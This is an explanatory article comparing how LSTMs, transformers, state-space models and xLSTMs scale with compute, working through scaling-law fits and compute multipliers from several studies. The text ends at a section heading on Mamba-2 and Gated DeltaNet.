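# Do Different Neural Network Architectures Converge? Scaling Curves, Learned Representations and the Role of Data and Compute

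## What does it mean for neural network architectures to converge?

A neural network's architecture specifies which operations it performs, in what order, and on vectors of what size. Training adjusts only the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the operations use. Recurrent networks were the leading architecture for language models until about 2017, when transformers began to replace them, and state-space models became a serious rival in the 2020s. Several studies find that error falls along similar curves in these architectures as training compute grows, and that they learn similar features. People call this convergence, but the word covers at least four claims of very different strength. Interest in convergence comes from a larger thesis that architecture matters less than data and compute.

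### How each family passes information along a text

Software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position each of these networks outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, so confident correct predictions produce a low loss and confident wrong ones produce a high loss. To predict well at one position, the network needs information from earlier positions. The part of the architecture that provides this information is called sequence mixing, and the families differ most in this part.

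The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the classic recurrent design. It reads one token at a time and carries along a memory of fixed size. *MolGraph-xLSTM* (2025), which applies a descendant of the LSTM to molecules, gives the update as

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ z_t

where c_t is the memory after token t, z_t is the new content, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory survives and the input gate i_t how much of the new content enters; a third gate controls how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network. In the original LSTM the gates depend on the network's own output at the previous token, so step t cannot start until step t−1 has finished. That suits graphics processors badly, since they owe their speed to doing many things at once. Learning runs into trouble too, because the training signal has to travel back through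 every step and fades on the way. The blog post *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) treats this fading as the deeper problem of the two, since extra hardware does nothing for it.

A transformer uses attention instead of a running memory. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made attention the only means of mixing information across a sequence. For every token, the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. A name 900 tokens back is therefore one step away, whereas a recurrent layer would need 900 steps to carry it forward. The network can also process all positions of a training text in parallel. However, it has to compare every token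 with every earlier one, which makes about half a million pairs for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for a text of 10,000.

State-space models go back to a fixed-size memory but simplify the update. Stripped down, it looks like this:

h_t = d_t · h_(t−1) + u_t

The state h_t is the old state, shrunk by a decay factor d_t, plus the contribution u_t of the current token. The update is linear in the old state, and neither d_t nor u_t depends on that state, so a computer can combine steps in any grouping (say 1 to 500 and 501 to 1,000 at the same time) and join the results afterwards. Early versions used the same decay at every token, so they could not keep one word and drop the next based on content. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made the update depend on the current token. With this change, the model solves a copying task that is difficult for models with a constant update, in which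 the tokens to remember sit at random distances among irrelevant ones.

Gu and Dao describe the choice between these designs as one about compression. Attention keeps the whole context, so the memory and time it needs grow with the length of the text. Recurrent and state-space models compress the context into a fixed-size state. This makes them efficient on long texts, but their performance is limited by how well they compress the context.

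Some of the convergence between architectures comes from designers borrowing across families. The LSTM and state-space updates above are closely related. One of the two new LSTM variants in *xLSTM* (2024) is closer still to the state-space update, because it drops the dependence on the previous output so that it can train in parallel. Designers now also interleave state-space layers with attention layers inside one model, according to *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*.

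### What the designs have in common

Modern language models look much alike apart from their sequence mixing, the step that moves information between tokens. In a transformer, attention does this mixing and alternates with a feedforward layer, a small network that processes each token separately. Each attention or feedforward layer adds its output to a running vector for each token instead of replacing it. These additions, called residual connections, make deep networks trainable. If layers only multiplied one another's output, the signal would grow or shrink exponentially with depth.

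State-space and newer recurrent models share most of their components with transformers. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes a Mamba language model made up of an embedding that turns tokens into vectors, the Mamba layer, a feedforward network, and a linear map to next-token probabilities. Replacing the Mamba layer with attention would make it a one-layer transformer. The replacement is less direct in the original Mamba, which builds the feedforward part into its own block. The blocks of *xLSTM*, like those of a transformer, use residual connections. All of these models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loss is nearly always based on next-token prediction.

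*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a parameter count from which we can work out how much of a model this common part makes up. With the standard proportions, a transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, of which 8d² belong to the feedforward layer. Two thirds of the weights, excluding embeddings, are therefore in a component that does no sequence mixing. A transformer and a state-space model often differ only in the remaining third, so it is less surprising that they behave alike than it would be if the two designs had nothing in common.

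### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for the loss as a function of scale. For training compute the usual form is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the compute, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its level, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

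Training compute is roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The same compute could also train a smaller model on more text. A fair scaling curve shows the lowest loss achievable with each compute budget, so researchers have to tune the size and training settings of each architecture before comparing two of them.

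Subtracting E from the loss and taking logarithms gives the equation of a straight line: log(L − E) = log A − a·log C. On logarithmic axes, a is the steepness of the line and A sets its height. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050 for transformers on web text. They fitted the formula without E, in effect treating all the loss as reducible, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.

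An exponent of 0.05 means a very shallow slope. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 11%, and halving that loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

### Four claims in one word

In its weakest sense, convergence means that two architectures share the *same functional form*. Each follows a power law, with its own E, A and a. A laboratory can therefore train small models of either architecture, fit the curve and extrapolate, but the two can still differ in performance. For example, if one design has an exponent of 0.05 and another 0.06, and both start from the same reducible loss, then after a millionfold increase in compute the first design's reducible loss is about 15% higher. It needs about 16 times the compute to match the second, and this factor keeps growing with scale.

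If the two also have the *same exponent* (and the same E), their lines on the log-log plot run parallel. One design may still be better, but its advantage is a constant factor in compute at every scale, so a ranking from small experiments also holds for large ones. Whether real architectures have equal exponents has to be measured. The values of E must also match. If one design cannot use some of the information in the text, for instance because its memory is too small, its loss levels off at a higher value, and no amount of compute closes the gap.

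The claim that two architectures have the *same curve* is stricter. It means that E, A and a all agree, so a given amount of compute gives the same loss in either design. The choice of architecture could still make a large difference to time and money, because the number of operations is a poor guide to both. An LSTM that has to process a text token by token can leave most of a processor idle while performing the same number of operations as a transformer. Two models with identical training curves can also differ severalfold in what they cost to run on long documents.

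The last claim is that architectures arrive at the *same internal solution*, meaning the same features and the same arrangement of inputs in their internal activations. Scaling curves cannot establish this, because the loss is an average over many predictions and two networks can reach the same average with different strengths. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the language model GPT-3, Gwern (2020) compares a model that picks "he" or "she" at random with one that always gets the pronoun right. He puts the difference between them at less than 0.02 bits per character, when the total loss is between one and two bits. A network can therefore lack a whole piece of grammar with little visible effect on its scaling curve.

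Networks that learn similar features may not be equally efficient, since one could need ten times as much compute as the other to learn them. To tell whether two networks have learned similar features, researchers have to examine the networks' internals, either by scoring representational alignment (how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs) or by matching individual features.

### What a small gap costs

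Take two architectures with the same E and the same exponent, where the constant A1 of the worse one is larger than the constant A2 of the better one. They reach equal loss when

A1·C1^(−a) = A2·C2^(−a)

and solving for the ratio of compute gives

C1/C2 = (A1/A2)^(1/a)

This ratio, called the compute multiplier or compute-equivalent gain, is how many times as much training compute the worse design needs for the same result. When a is small, the exponent 1/a turns a small difference in loss into a large difference in compute. With a = 0.05 the exponent is 20, so a design whose reducible loss is 5% higher at equal compute needs 1.05^20, or about 2.7, times as much compute to match the better one. If price is proportional to compute, matching a $10 million training run of the better design would cost about $27 million.

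| Extra reducible loss at equal compute | Multiplier, a = 0.05 | Multiplier, a = 0.10 | Multiplier, a = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 38 | 6.2 | 2.5 |

Many readers would see two loss curves 5% apart on a graph as the same line. Over the eight orders of magnitude of compute that Kaplan and colleagues report, an exponent of 0.05 lowers the loss by a factor of only 2.5. If the plot just fits that range of loss, the two curves are separated by about a twentieth of its height.

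The gap and the exponent used to calculate the multiplier must refer to the same quantity, either the total loss or the reducible loss. Suppose that E makes up three quarters of the total loss. A 1% gap in total loss is then a 4% gap in reducible loss. The reducible loss also falls about four times as steeply in proportion, with an exponent near 0.2, compared with 0.05 for the total loss. Either matching pair gives a multiplier of about 1.2, but combining the 4% gap with the 0.05 exponent wrongly gives 2.2.

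Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of transformers at a fixed number of weights and found that the loss changed by only a few percent, a result people often cite as evidence that architecture hardly matters. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of a narrower one with 48. By the same conversion, using their exponent of 0.076 for model size, making up a 3% deficit would take about 1.5 times as many weights. That difference is negligible in a forecast that spans eight orders of magnitude, but it would probably matter to a company paying for the extra weights. The experiment also compared only transformers, so it cannot show that a different kind of sequence mixing would do as well.

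### Where the thesis comes from

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the text people quote most often for the view that compute matters more than design. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built in what they knew about the domain and made progress for a while, but were then overtaken by methods that relied on search or learning at scale.

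Sutton's essay argues against hand-built knowledge and does not compare network architectures. It applies to them only indirectly, through inductive bias, the tendency of a design to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If built-in preferences are a form of built-in knowledge, they should matter less as compute grows. Sutton's own example from vision only partly supports this, because the winning networks kept convolution (the same small filter applied all over the image) and certain invariances, which are architectural choices. More compute also helps a method only if the method can use it, and that ability varies between designs.

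Gwern applied the argument to language models a year later. His strong scaling hypothesis holds that ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge from training ever larger networks "once we find a scalable architecture like self-attention or convolutions". He thought recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and that the advantage of transformers seemed to be mostly efficiency. He therefore expected different designs to reach similar abilities eventually, but allowed for a large multiplier between them. He said that large recurrent networks are much more expensive to train.

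Forum debates on the hypothesis centered on the same distinction. One side held that the training task and the data matter far more than the architecture, but granted that architecture affects where performance starts and how fast it improves. Critics replied that older recurrent networks had stopped making good use of extra size, and that it matters if a design cannot make use of more compute. The first side's concession is substantial, because where performance starts and how fast it improves correspond to A and a, the formula's only parameters besides the floor E.

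James Betker, then an engineer at OpenAI, made the boldest claim of convergence after training many generative models there. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, Betker (2023) wrote that models trained on the same data end up at the same point if they have enough weights and training time. He reported that convolutional image generators produced the same pictures as transformer-based ones, and wrote that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". The post is a few paragraphs of personal observation without measurements. It describes agreement in outputs, which is a stronger condition than equal loss but doesn't show that the models work the same way internally, because two different computations can give the same answers. The claim also applies only to models with enough weights and training. Betker himself describes everything apart from the dataset as a means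 of delivering compute efficiently, so even if he is entirely right, one design could still need ten times as much compute as another to reach the same point.

Much therefore depends on Gwern's condition that somebody has first found a scalable architecture. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* argues that clean scaling laws appear only after designers have removed the bottlenecks that would stop a network from improving with size, such as fading training signals or a memory too small for the text, and that removing them is the main purpose of architecture research. If so, the designs that researchers compare on a scaling plot have already been selected for their ability to scale, and their similarity may be due as much to the removal of bottlenecks as to the data.

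## Did older recurrent networks scale like transformers?

Older recurrent networks probably did not scale like transformers. Two studies, one on speech and one on text, have fitted curves of loss against compute for both LSTMs and transformers, and in both the transformer's loss falls more steeply. An earlier and often cited study found nearly equal exponents across architectures, but it included no transformers. LSTMs are a useful test of convergence because they are the main design that transformers replaced in language modelling. The evidence is thin, though. The text experiment stops at around 10^17 operations, and its LSTM may not have been strong.

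### Early comparisons

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as the training set grows. For language, the researchers trained LSTMs with two and four layers, along with recurrent highway networks, which pass each token through several steps of computation before updating the memory. The training sets ranged from 0.1% to 40% of a collection of a billion words, and the researchers searched for the best model size for each one. Error fell as a power of the training set size, with the same exponent, 0.0656, for all three designs to within about 1%, although the four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer one. Two different speech recognisers also had the same exponent as each other, about 0.299. The paper concluded that a better architecture lowers the error curve without making it steeper.

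That conclusion covers a narrow set of designs. The transformer appeared only that year, and even the speech recogniser that used attention read its input through LSTM layers. The curves also plot error against data, and designs with equal exponents in data can have different exponents in compute, because model size may need to grow faster with data in one design than in another. The size of the best two-layer LSTM grew as the 0.69 power of the training set size, and that of the best four-layer LSTM as the 0.78 power. If compute is proportional to model size times data, it grows as the 1.69 and 1.78 powers of training set size, and the exponents in compute are 0.039 and 0.037. The difference is tiny here, but a plot against data wouldn't show a large one either.

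Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers in 2020. They trained both on the same web text, with a context of 1,024 tokens, and plotted the loss against the number of weights outside the embedding. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later tokens, as one would expect, since an LSTM's fixed-size memory has more to hold as the text goes on. In the transformers, the loss fell as a power of the token's position, with larger exponents for larger models. The average gap between the designs therefore depends on the length of the texts, and should be smaller for short ones.

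The comparison gives no compute exponent for LSTMs, and ranking models by number of weights can produce a different order than ranking them by compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly did slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of weights, but slightly worse than standard transformers with the same compute.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, fit compute exponents for LSTMs and transformers. At Amazon, they trained networks to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in homes. The networks differed only in their middle layers, which were either LSTM or transformer layers. The exponent was 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the transformers, so halving the reducible loss takes 63.5 times the compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times with a transformer. The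 LSTMs were better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected transformers to overtake them as models grew.

The same irreducible loss, 0.306, fitted both designs. Droppo and Elibol took this as a hint that the irreducible loss depends on the data rather than the network. If so, the LSTM would eventually reach the same loss as the transformer, but it would need more and more compute to do so. However, they describe only one schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), apparently used for all models. Some of the difference in slope could arise because that schedule suited transformers better.

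### The experiment on text

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran a similar comparison for language. They wanted to know where the past decade's gains in training efficiency had come from, and suspected that some innovations save more compute at larger scales. They have since revised the paper, and its latest version compares three designs:

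- a modern transformer with the components now in common use
- a "retro" transformer, in which they replaced four of those choices with approximations of 2017 practice
- an LSTM with a single layer, based on a strong recipe from 2017

All three trained on C4, a large web text dataset, in sequences of 128 tokens. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million weights and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. Every model trained on 40 tokens per weight, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run stopped before making the best use of its compute. Training past that point doesn't harm the fit, which uses only the lowest loss that any model in the family reached at each level of compute.

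The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design by trying eight values at each of 11 model widths, in short runs with 5% of the recommended training text. They then fitted a formula that gives the best learning rate for any model size. Their separate estimates of the irreducible loss for each design were all close to 1.9, so they subtracted 1.9 from every loss and fitted a power law to the results at 10^16 operations and above.

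| Design | Exponent a | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Transformer with 2017-era parts | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The statistical margins on the exponents are at most 0.001. The coefficient A is the reducible loss that the formula would give for a training run of one operation, so having the smallest A doesn't make the LSTM the best design. At 10^17 operations the fits give a total loss of about 4.2 for the modern transformer and 4.8 for the LSTM.

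### The compute multiplier when exponents differ

The compute multiplier is constant only if the two designs have the same exponent. Otherwise it depends on scale. Let design 1 be the LSTM and design 2 the modern transformer. They reach the same loss when

A1·C1^(−a1) = A2·C2^(−a2)

Solving for the transformer's compute gives

C2 = (A2/A1)^(1/a2) · C1^(a1/a2)

and dividing C1 by this gives the multiplier:

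C1/C2 = (A1/A2)^(1/a2) · C1^(1 − a1/a2)

If a1 and a2 are equal, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier equals the constant. With the fitted values, the constant is (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093), or about 1/4,170, and the power of C1 is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.2796. The multiplier is therefore C1^0.2796 / 4,170, which nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

This formula gives the compute a transformer would need to match a given LSTM run. If we instead start from a transformer run and calculate the compute an LSTM would need to match it, the gap is much larger, because the matching LSTM run uses more compute and the gap grows with compute.

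| Budget (operations) | Multiplier if the LSTM has this budget | Multiplier if the transformer has this budget | Position relative to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 14 | 37 | About the end of the LSTM runs |
| 10^19 | 49 | 220 | 100 times beyond them |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,250 | 100,000 times beyond them |

At six operations per weight per token, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 operations and the largest transformer run about 2 × 10^17, so only the figure of 14 in the table is based on measured runs. Even the 37 assumes an LSTM trained with 3.7 × 10^18 operations, more than any LSTM in the study used. Gundlach and colleagues give two multipliers near their data, 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5. On the rounded fit, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 operations to reach 2.5, so the second multiplier probably involves some extrapolation too.

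Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a multiplier of about 77 for the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. They note that an earlier analysis of published language models attributed a factor of 60 to the same change. This lends some support to the order of magnitude, but the earlier estimate was a single factor, so it can't confirm that the gap grows.

The LSTM's multiplier grows 25-fold between 10^17 and 10^22 operations. A laboratory that compared the two designs only at the low end would find a clear advantage for the transformer, but would greatly underestimate that advantage at the high end.

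### How far to trust the LSTM's exponent

The LSTM may have been badly tuned. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), adjusting training settings wrongly as models grow produces a worse compute-optimal scaling law, so poor tuning can be mistaken for a poor architecture. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and acknowledge that better settings might shrink the gap or change the exponent. Tuning has already narrowed a similar gap between optimisers, the rules that turn training errors into weight changes. Researchers long thought that plain stochastic gradient descent was much worse for transformers than the standard optimiser, Adam, until a 2025 study found settings that closed most of the gap.

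Apart from the learning rate, most of the LSTM's settings came from a 2017 study and stayed fixed as the models grew. One of these settings limited how far the training signal could travel back through the text. The LSTM learned from segments of 32 tokens, while the transformer's signal could cross all 128. The LSTM was therefore not directly trained to keep information for longer than 32 tokens, although its memory still carried over from one segment to the next if the setup followed standard practice. This handicap comes from the training procedure rather than the architecture. Such limits are usually set to save computer memory during training.

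I would worry more about where the LSTM's weights are.

The paper's settings imply that the largest LSTM has a token table of 50,257 entries with 384 numbers each. The table holds 19.3 million of the model's 20.5 million weights, which leaves only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, by contrast, the 16 layers hold more than half of the 29 million weights. Most of the LSTM's compute also went to the table, because the network uses it to compute output probabilities. Enlarging this LSTM mainly meant enlarging the table, so its scaling exponent may not hold for a large LSTM, where the table would be a small share of the weights. At this scale, a two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer LSTM at every size and had a lower exponent.

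The short texts, by contrast, favor the recurrent networks. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers on later tokens, and a sequence of 128 tokens has few of those. Longer texts would probably increase the transformer's advantage in loss, although attention would also use more compute per token.

The transformer's exponent is better supported than the LSTM's. Its value of 0.093 agrees with an independent study of compute-optimal transformers, which found values between 0.092 and 0.106 with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. The exponents also changed little when the assumed irreducible loss was varied from 1.6 to 2.2. But the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 has no comparable independent check, and the LSTM fit spans only about one order of magnitude in compute.

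Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their efficiency estimate depends on the 0.026 gap between the exponents. Their main estimate is that a training run at the 2023 level, 1.3 × 10^22 operations, was 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. This includes gains from dividing compute better between model size and data, and from several smaller improvements. They then changed the gap by 25% while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, so that the line pivoted around a point inside the data. The estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is less informative because it also changes the predicted losses in the range they had measured.

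If better tuning raised the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.0735, closing a quarter of the gap, the estimated total would fall by a factor of seven. The statistical margin of 0.001 doesn't cover errors of this kind. Another sign of uncertainty is that Gundlach and colleagues give the total as 6,930 in the abstract listed by the machine learning conference ICML, about twice the figure in the paper's latest version.

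The evidence that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs is stronger than the evidence for how large the gap is. Tuning would have to add 0.026 to the LSTM's exponent to make the two lines parallel, which is four times the shift in the sensitivity test, and Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper transformer curve on a different task. But their fits imply that a thousandfold increase in the LSTM's compute raises the multiplier only about threefold, compared with about sevenfold in the fits of Gundlach and colleagues. A multiplier in the hundreds at 10^22 operations is a reasonable extrapolation, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate also applies only to the classic LSTM, since the experiment left out later designs such as the xLSTM.

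### Why newer transformer parts barely changed the exponent

The modern transformer has an exponent of 0.093 and the retro transformer has one of 0.089. From 10^17 to 10^22 operations, this difference would raise the retro transformer's compute multiplier by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 25 for the LSTM. The two transformers differ in four ways: the nonlinear function in the feedforward layer, the rescaling of activations (normalisation), how the network represents a token's position, and the learning-rate schedule.

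Gundlach and colleagues also measured such changes one at a time, in a transformer with 3.6 million weights. Normalising before each layer instead of after it saved the most, with a multiplier of 1.87. A newer position encoding gave 1.44 and a newer nonlinear function 1.17, while the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. The separate estimates for the four reverted choices multiply to a predicted gain of 3.55, but reverting all four together lost only a factor of 1.33. An old component seems to do worse among modern components than among its original ones, which the researchers compare to putting a Model T engine into a modern car.

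They don't establish why these gains stay nearly constant with scale. A plausible explanation is that the changes don't affect what information can reach a prediction, since both transformers have the same attention and residual connections. Better normalisation makes training steadier, and a better nonlinear function makes each layer somewhat more effective, by roughly the same proportion in small and large networks. Replacing an LSTM with a transformer does change what information can reach a prediction. The LSTM's limit should matter more as a model improves, because a weak model gains mostly from learning common words and short phrases, while a stronger one has to use more distant context to keep improving.

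The position-by-position losses of Kaplan and colleagues fit this account, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* also attributes the transformer's better exponent to its use of long contexts. Long contexts can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gundlach and colleagues found a large difference in slope with only 128 tokens. Either an LSTM's memory is already a constraint at that length, or some of the difference comes from the shallow network and its training. Gundlach and colleagues also expect the benefit of the transformer's newer position encoding to depend on sequence length, so it could be larger in models that read long documents than in their experiment.

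Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception within the transformer family. They replace the feedforward layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token, so the network can hold many more weights without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this change and, based on other studies, counted it as a constant gain of about 2 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, argues that the gain grows with scale. It cites two estimates that differ widely, 7 times at 10^22 operations and 20 times at 10^20, but in both the gain increases with compute.

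## Do state-space models and newer recurrent networks scale like transformers?

The newer recurrent networks scale much more like transformers than the LSTM did. In a study of 672 models, the xLSTM improved with compute at almost the same rate as a transformer and needed less compute to reach the same loss, though its lead seems to shrink as models grow. In another study, however, Mamba-2 fell behind the transformer at a billion weights. Developers of large models mostly combine recurrent layers with attention, and these hybrids have a better record than purely recurrent networks.

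### What changed after the LSTM

The newer networks avoid the LSTM's step-by-step training by making the update linear. According to *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026), the number of sequential steps and the length of the training signal's path then stay constant as the text grows, apart from logarithmic factors. Linear steps can be merged in pairs, then in pairs of pairs and so on, so a text of 8,192 tokens takes 13 rounds instead of the 8,192 sequential steps an LSTM needs.

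Software often cuts the text into chunks of perhaps 256 tokens. It compares tokens pairwise within each chunk, much as attention does, and passes only the memory from one chunk to the next. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The memory has also become much larger. In an LSTM it is a list of numbers, one for each unit. The xLSTM version that researchers have scaled to billions of weights keeps a table instead, which it updates like this:

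S_t = f_t · S_(t−1) + i_t · v_t k_tᵀ

S_t is the table after token t, and f_t and i_t are the forget and input gates, which now depend only on the current token. The vectors k_t and v_t are a key and a value, as in attention, and v_t k_tᵀ is the table of products of each entry of v_t with each entry of k_t. To read from the memory, the network multiplies the table by a query q_t. Apart from a rescaling, the result is a sum of all the values so far, each weighted by how well its key matches the query and by how much it has decayed through the forget gates.

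This is close to what attention computes, but attention stores every key and value separately, while the recurrent layer adds them all into one table, where values with similar keys get mixed together. A bigger table reduces the mixing. An LSTM layer 4,096 units wide stores 4,096 numbers in its memory, whereas an equally wide layer in a 7-billion-weight xLSTM stores eight tables of 256 by 512, or about a million numbers.

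The new design's linear update can't compute everything that an LSTM's nonlinear update can. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* proposes a way to train networks with nonlinear updates in parallel. A transformer first determines what the memory should contain after each token, and the recurrent network then learns each single step from one memory to the next. This worked better than standard training in small experiments, including one on children's stories, but the large scaling studies so far have all used linear updates.

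### The xLSTM experiment

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) used the same training recipe for 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers based on Meta's Llama 2 design. The models had 80 million to 7 billion weights and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text, mostly in sequences of 8,192 tokens. Even the smallest runs used 2.8 × 10^18 operations, more than 20 times as many as the largest LSTM run by Gundlach and colleagues.

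Comparing the two designs fairly requires a better count of operations than the usual six per weight per token, which leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. In a text of T tokens, each token has T/2 predecessors on average. For each predecessor, a layer of width d needs d multiplications to compare the query with the key and another d to weight the value. That adds T·d multiplications per token to the 12d² that involve the layer's weights. At 8,192 tokens, the extra work is about 89% of the counted work in a layer 768 wide and about 17% in a layer 4,096 wide. The usual count therefore makes transformers look more efficient than they are, especially small ones. Beck and colleagues instead calculated the operations of each design exactly.

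The best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer at every level of compute, over almost five orders of magnitude. To measure the slopes, the researchers grouped the runs by the number of training tokens per weight and fitted a power law to each group. The exponents were 0.046 to 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer. They barely changed between 22 tokens per weight, which is about optimal for a transformer, and several hundred, where developers overtrain a small model so that it takes less compute to run.

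In every group that contains both designs, the transformer's exponent is higher by 0.001 to 0.003. Even the largest difference would shrink the xLSTM's compute advantage by only about a third over a thousandfold increase in compute. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, the fits of Gundlach and colleagues imply a sevenfold change over the same range. Beck and colleagues list the exponents without margins of error, and each comes from a handful of runs, so the xLSTM and the transformer could well have the same slope.

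The xLSTM's exponent of 0.047 doesn't show that it scales worse than the old LSTM, for which Gundlach and colleagues found 0.067, because they subtracted an irreducible loss before fitting and Beck and colleagues did not. If half of the total loss were irreducible, subtracting it would raise an exponent of 0.047 to about 0.094. Beck and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate formula that includes an irreducible loss, but its value for the xLSTM varied between about 1.07 and 1.20 depending on a technical setting of the fit. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the two designs level off at the same loss.

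Three of the five researchers, including Sepp Hochreiter, have positions at NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM. The shared training recipe also came from an earlier xLSTM, which may have put the transformers at a slight disadvantage. The best size for a transformer grew as the 0.575 power of compute, almost exactly the 0.571 that an independent group had found under similar conditions. This suggests that the transformer baseline was sound, but it doesn't test how low the loss could have been with other settings.

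### Why the xLSTM needs less compute

In a second series of runs, Beck and colleagues fixed the compute budget and varied model size to find the best size for that budget. For a budget of 10^20 operations, they estimated from their fits that the best transformer has about 730 million weights and the best xLSTM about 1.05 billion, both trained on 17 to 18 billion tokens. When they plotted the loss of these best models against size, both designs fell close to a single line.

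They suggest that this is because sequence mixing takes less compute in an xLSTM than in a transformer, so the same compute budget allows more or wider layers. On this view, the size of the whole network determines the loss, and the two kinds of mixing work about equally well.

The shared line also makes it possible to estimate a compute multiplier. If two compute-optimal models of equal size have equal loss, the multiplier is the ratio of their training compute.

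| Compute-optimal size | Transformer (operations) | xLSTM (operations) | Multiplier | Within the measured budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 3.6 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 1 billion | 1.8 × 10^20 | 9.0 × 10^19 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 billion | 5.9 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 8 billion | 6.6 × 10^21 | 4.0 × 10^21 | 1.7 | No |
| 175 billion | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 | No |

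The advantage shrinks with size, as we would expect if it comes from mixing that takes less computation. At a fixed text length, attention's comparisons are a smaller share of the work in a wide network than in a narrow one, so replacing them saves proportionally less. The transformer's slightly steeper exponents are also consistent with a shrinking advantage. The last two rows are extrapolations, since the largest budget in this series was 6 × 10^20 operations.

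The xLSTM's lower compute for mixing tokens may not explain its whole advantage. According to the fits, a compute-optimal xLSTM with a billion weights trains on 16.4 billion tokens, and a transformer of that size on 22.8 billion. If their losses were equal, the xLSTM would also be learning more from each token, which is separate from how much compute mixing takes. But the points lie only close to the line. At these exponents, a 1.4-fold difference in compute corresponds to a difference of less than 2% in loss, which the scatter could easily hide.

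### How text length changes the comparison

All of these multipliers apply to texts of 8,192 tokens. Beck and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget runs with 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, using fewer budgets. The compute for an optimal transformer of a billion weights rose 64% between the shorter and longer texts, from 1.5 × 10^20 to 2.4 × 10^20 operations. For an xLSTM of the same size, it rose 11%. If the shared line also holds at these lengths, the multiplier rises from about 1.8 at 2,048 tokens to 2.6 at 16,384.

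These comparisons are valid only between models at the same sequence length. Longer sequences can hold longer documents, so the text changes with the length, and a lower loss at 16,384 tokens wouldn't necessarily mean a better model.

The xLSTM's advantage also depends on which transformer it is compared with. Beck and colleagues used a transformer with full attention (over all earlier tokens) in every layer. Some newer transformers restrict most of their layers to a window of nearby tokens, which avoids much of the computation that the xLSTM saves. The multiplier at long lengths would probably be smaller against such a transformer.

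In use, the xLSTM took 30% to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size to read a text of 16,000 tokens and produce its first new token. The xLSTM with 7 billion weights also produced each further token faster than a transformer with 160 million. These tests ran on a single graphics processor, whereas commercial services spread their models over many.

### Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet

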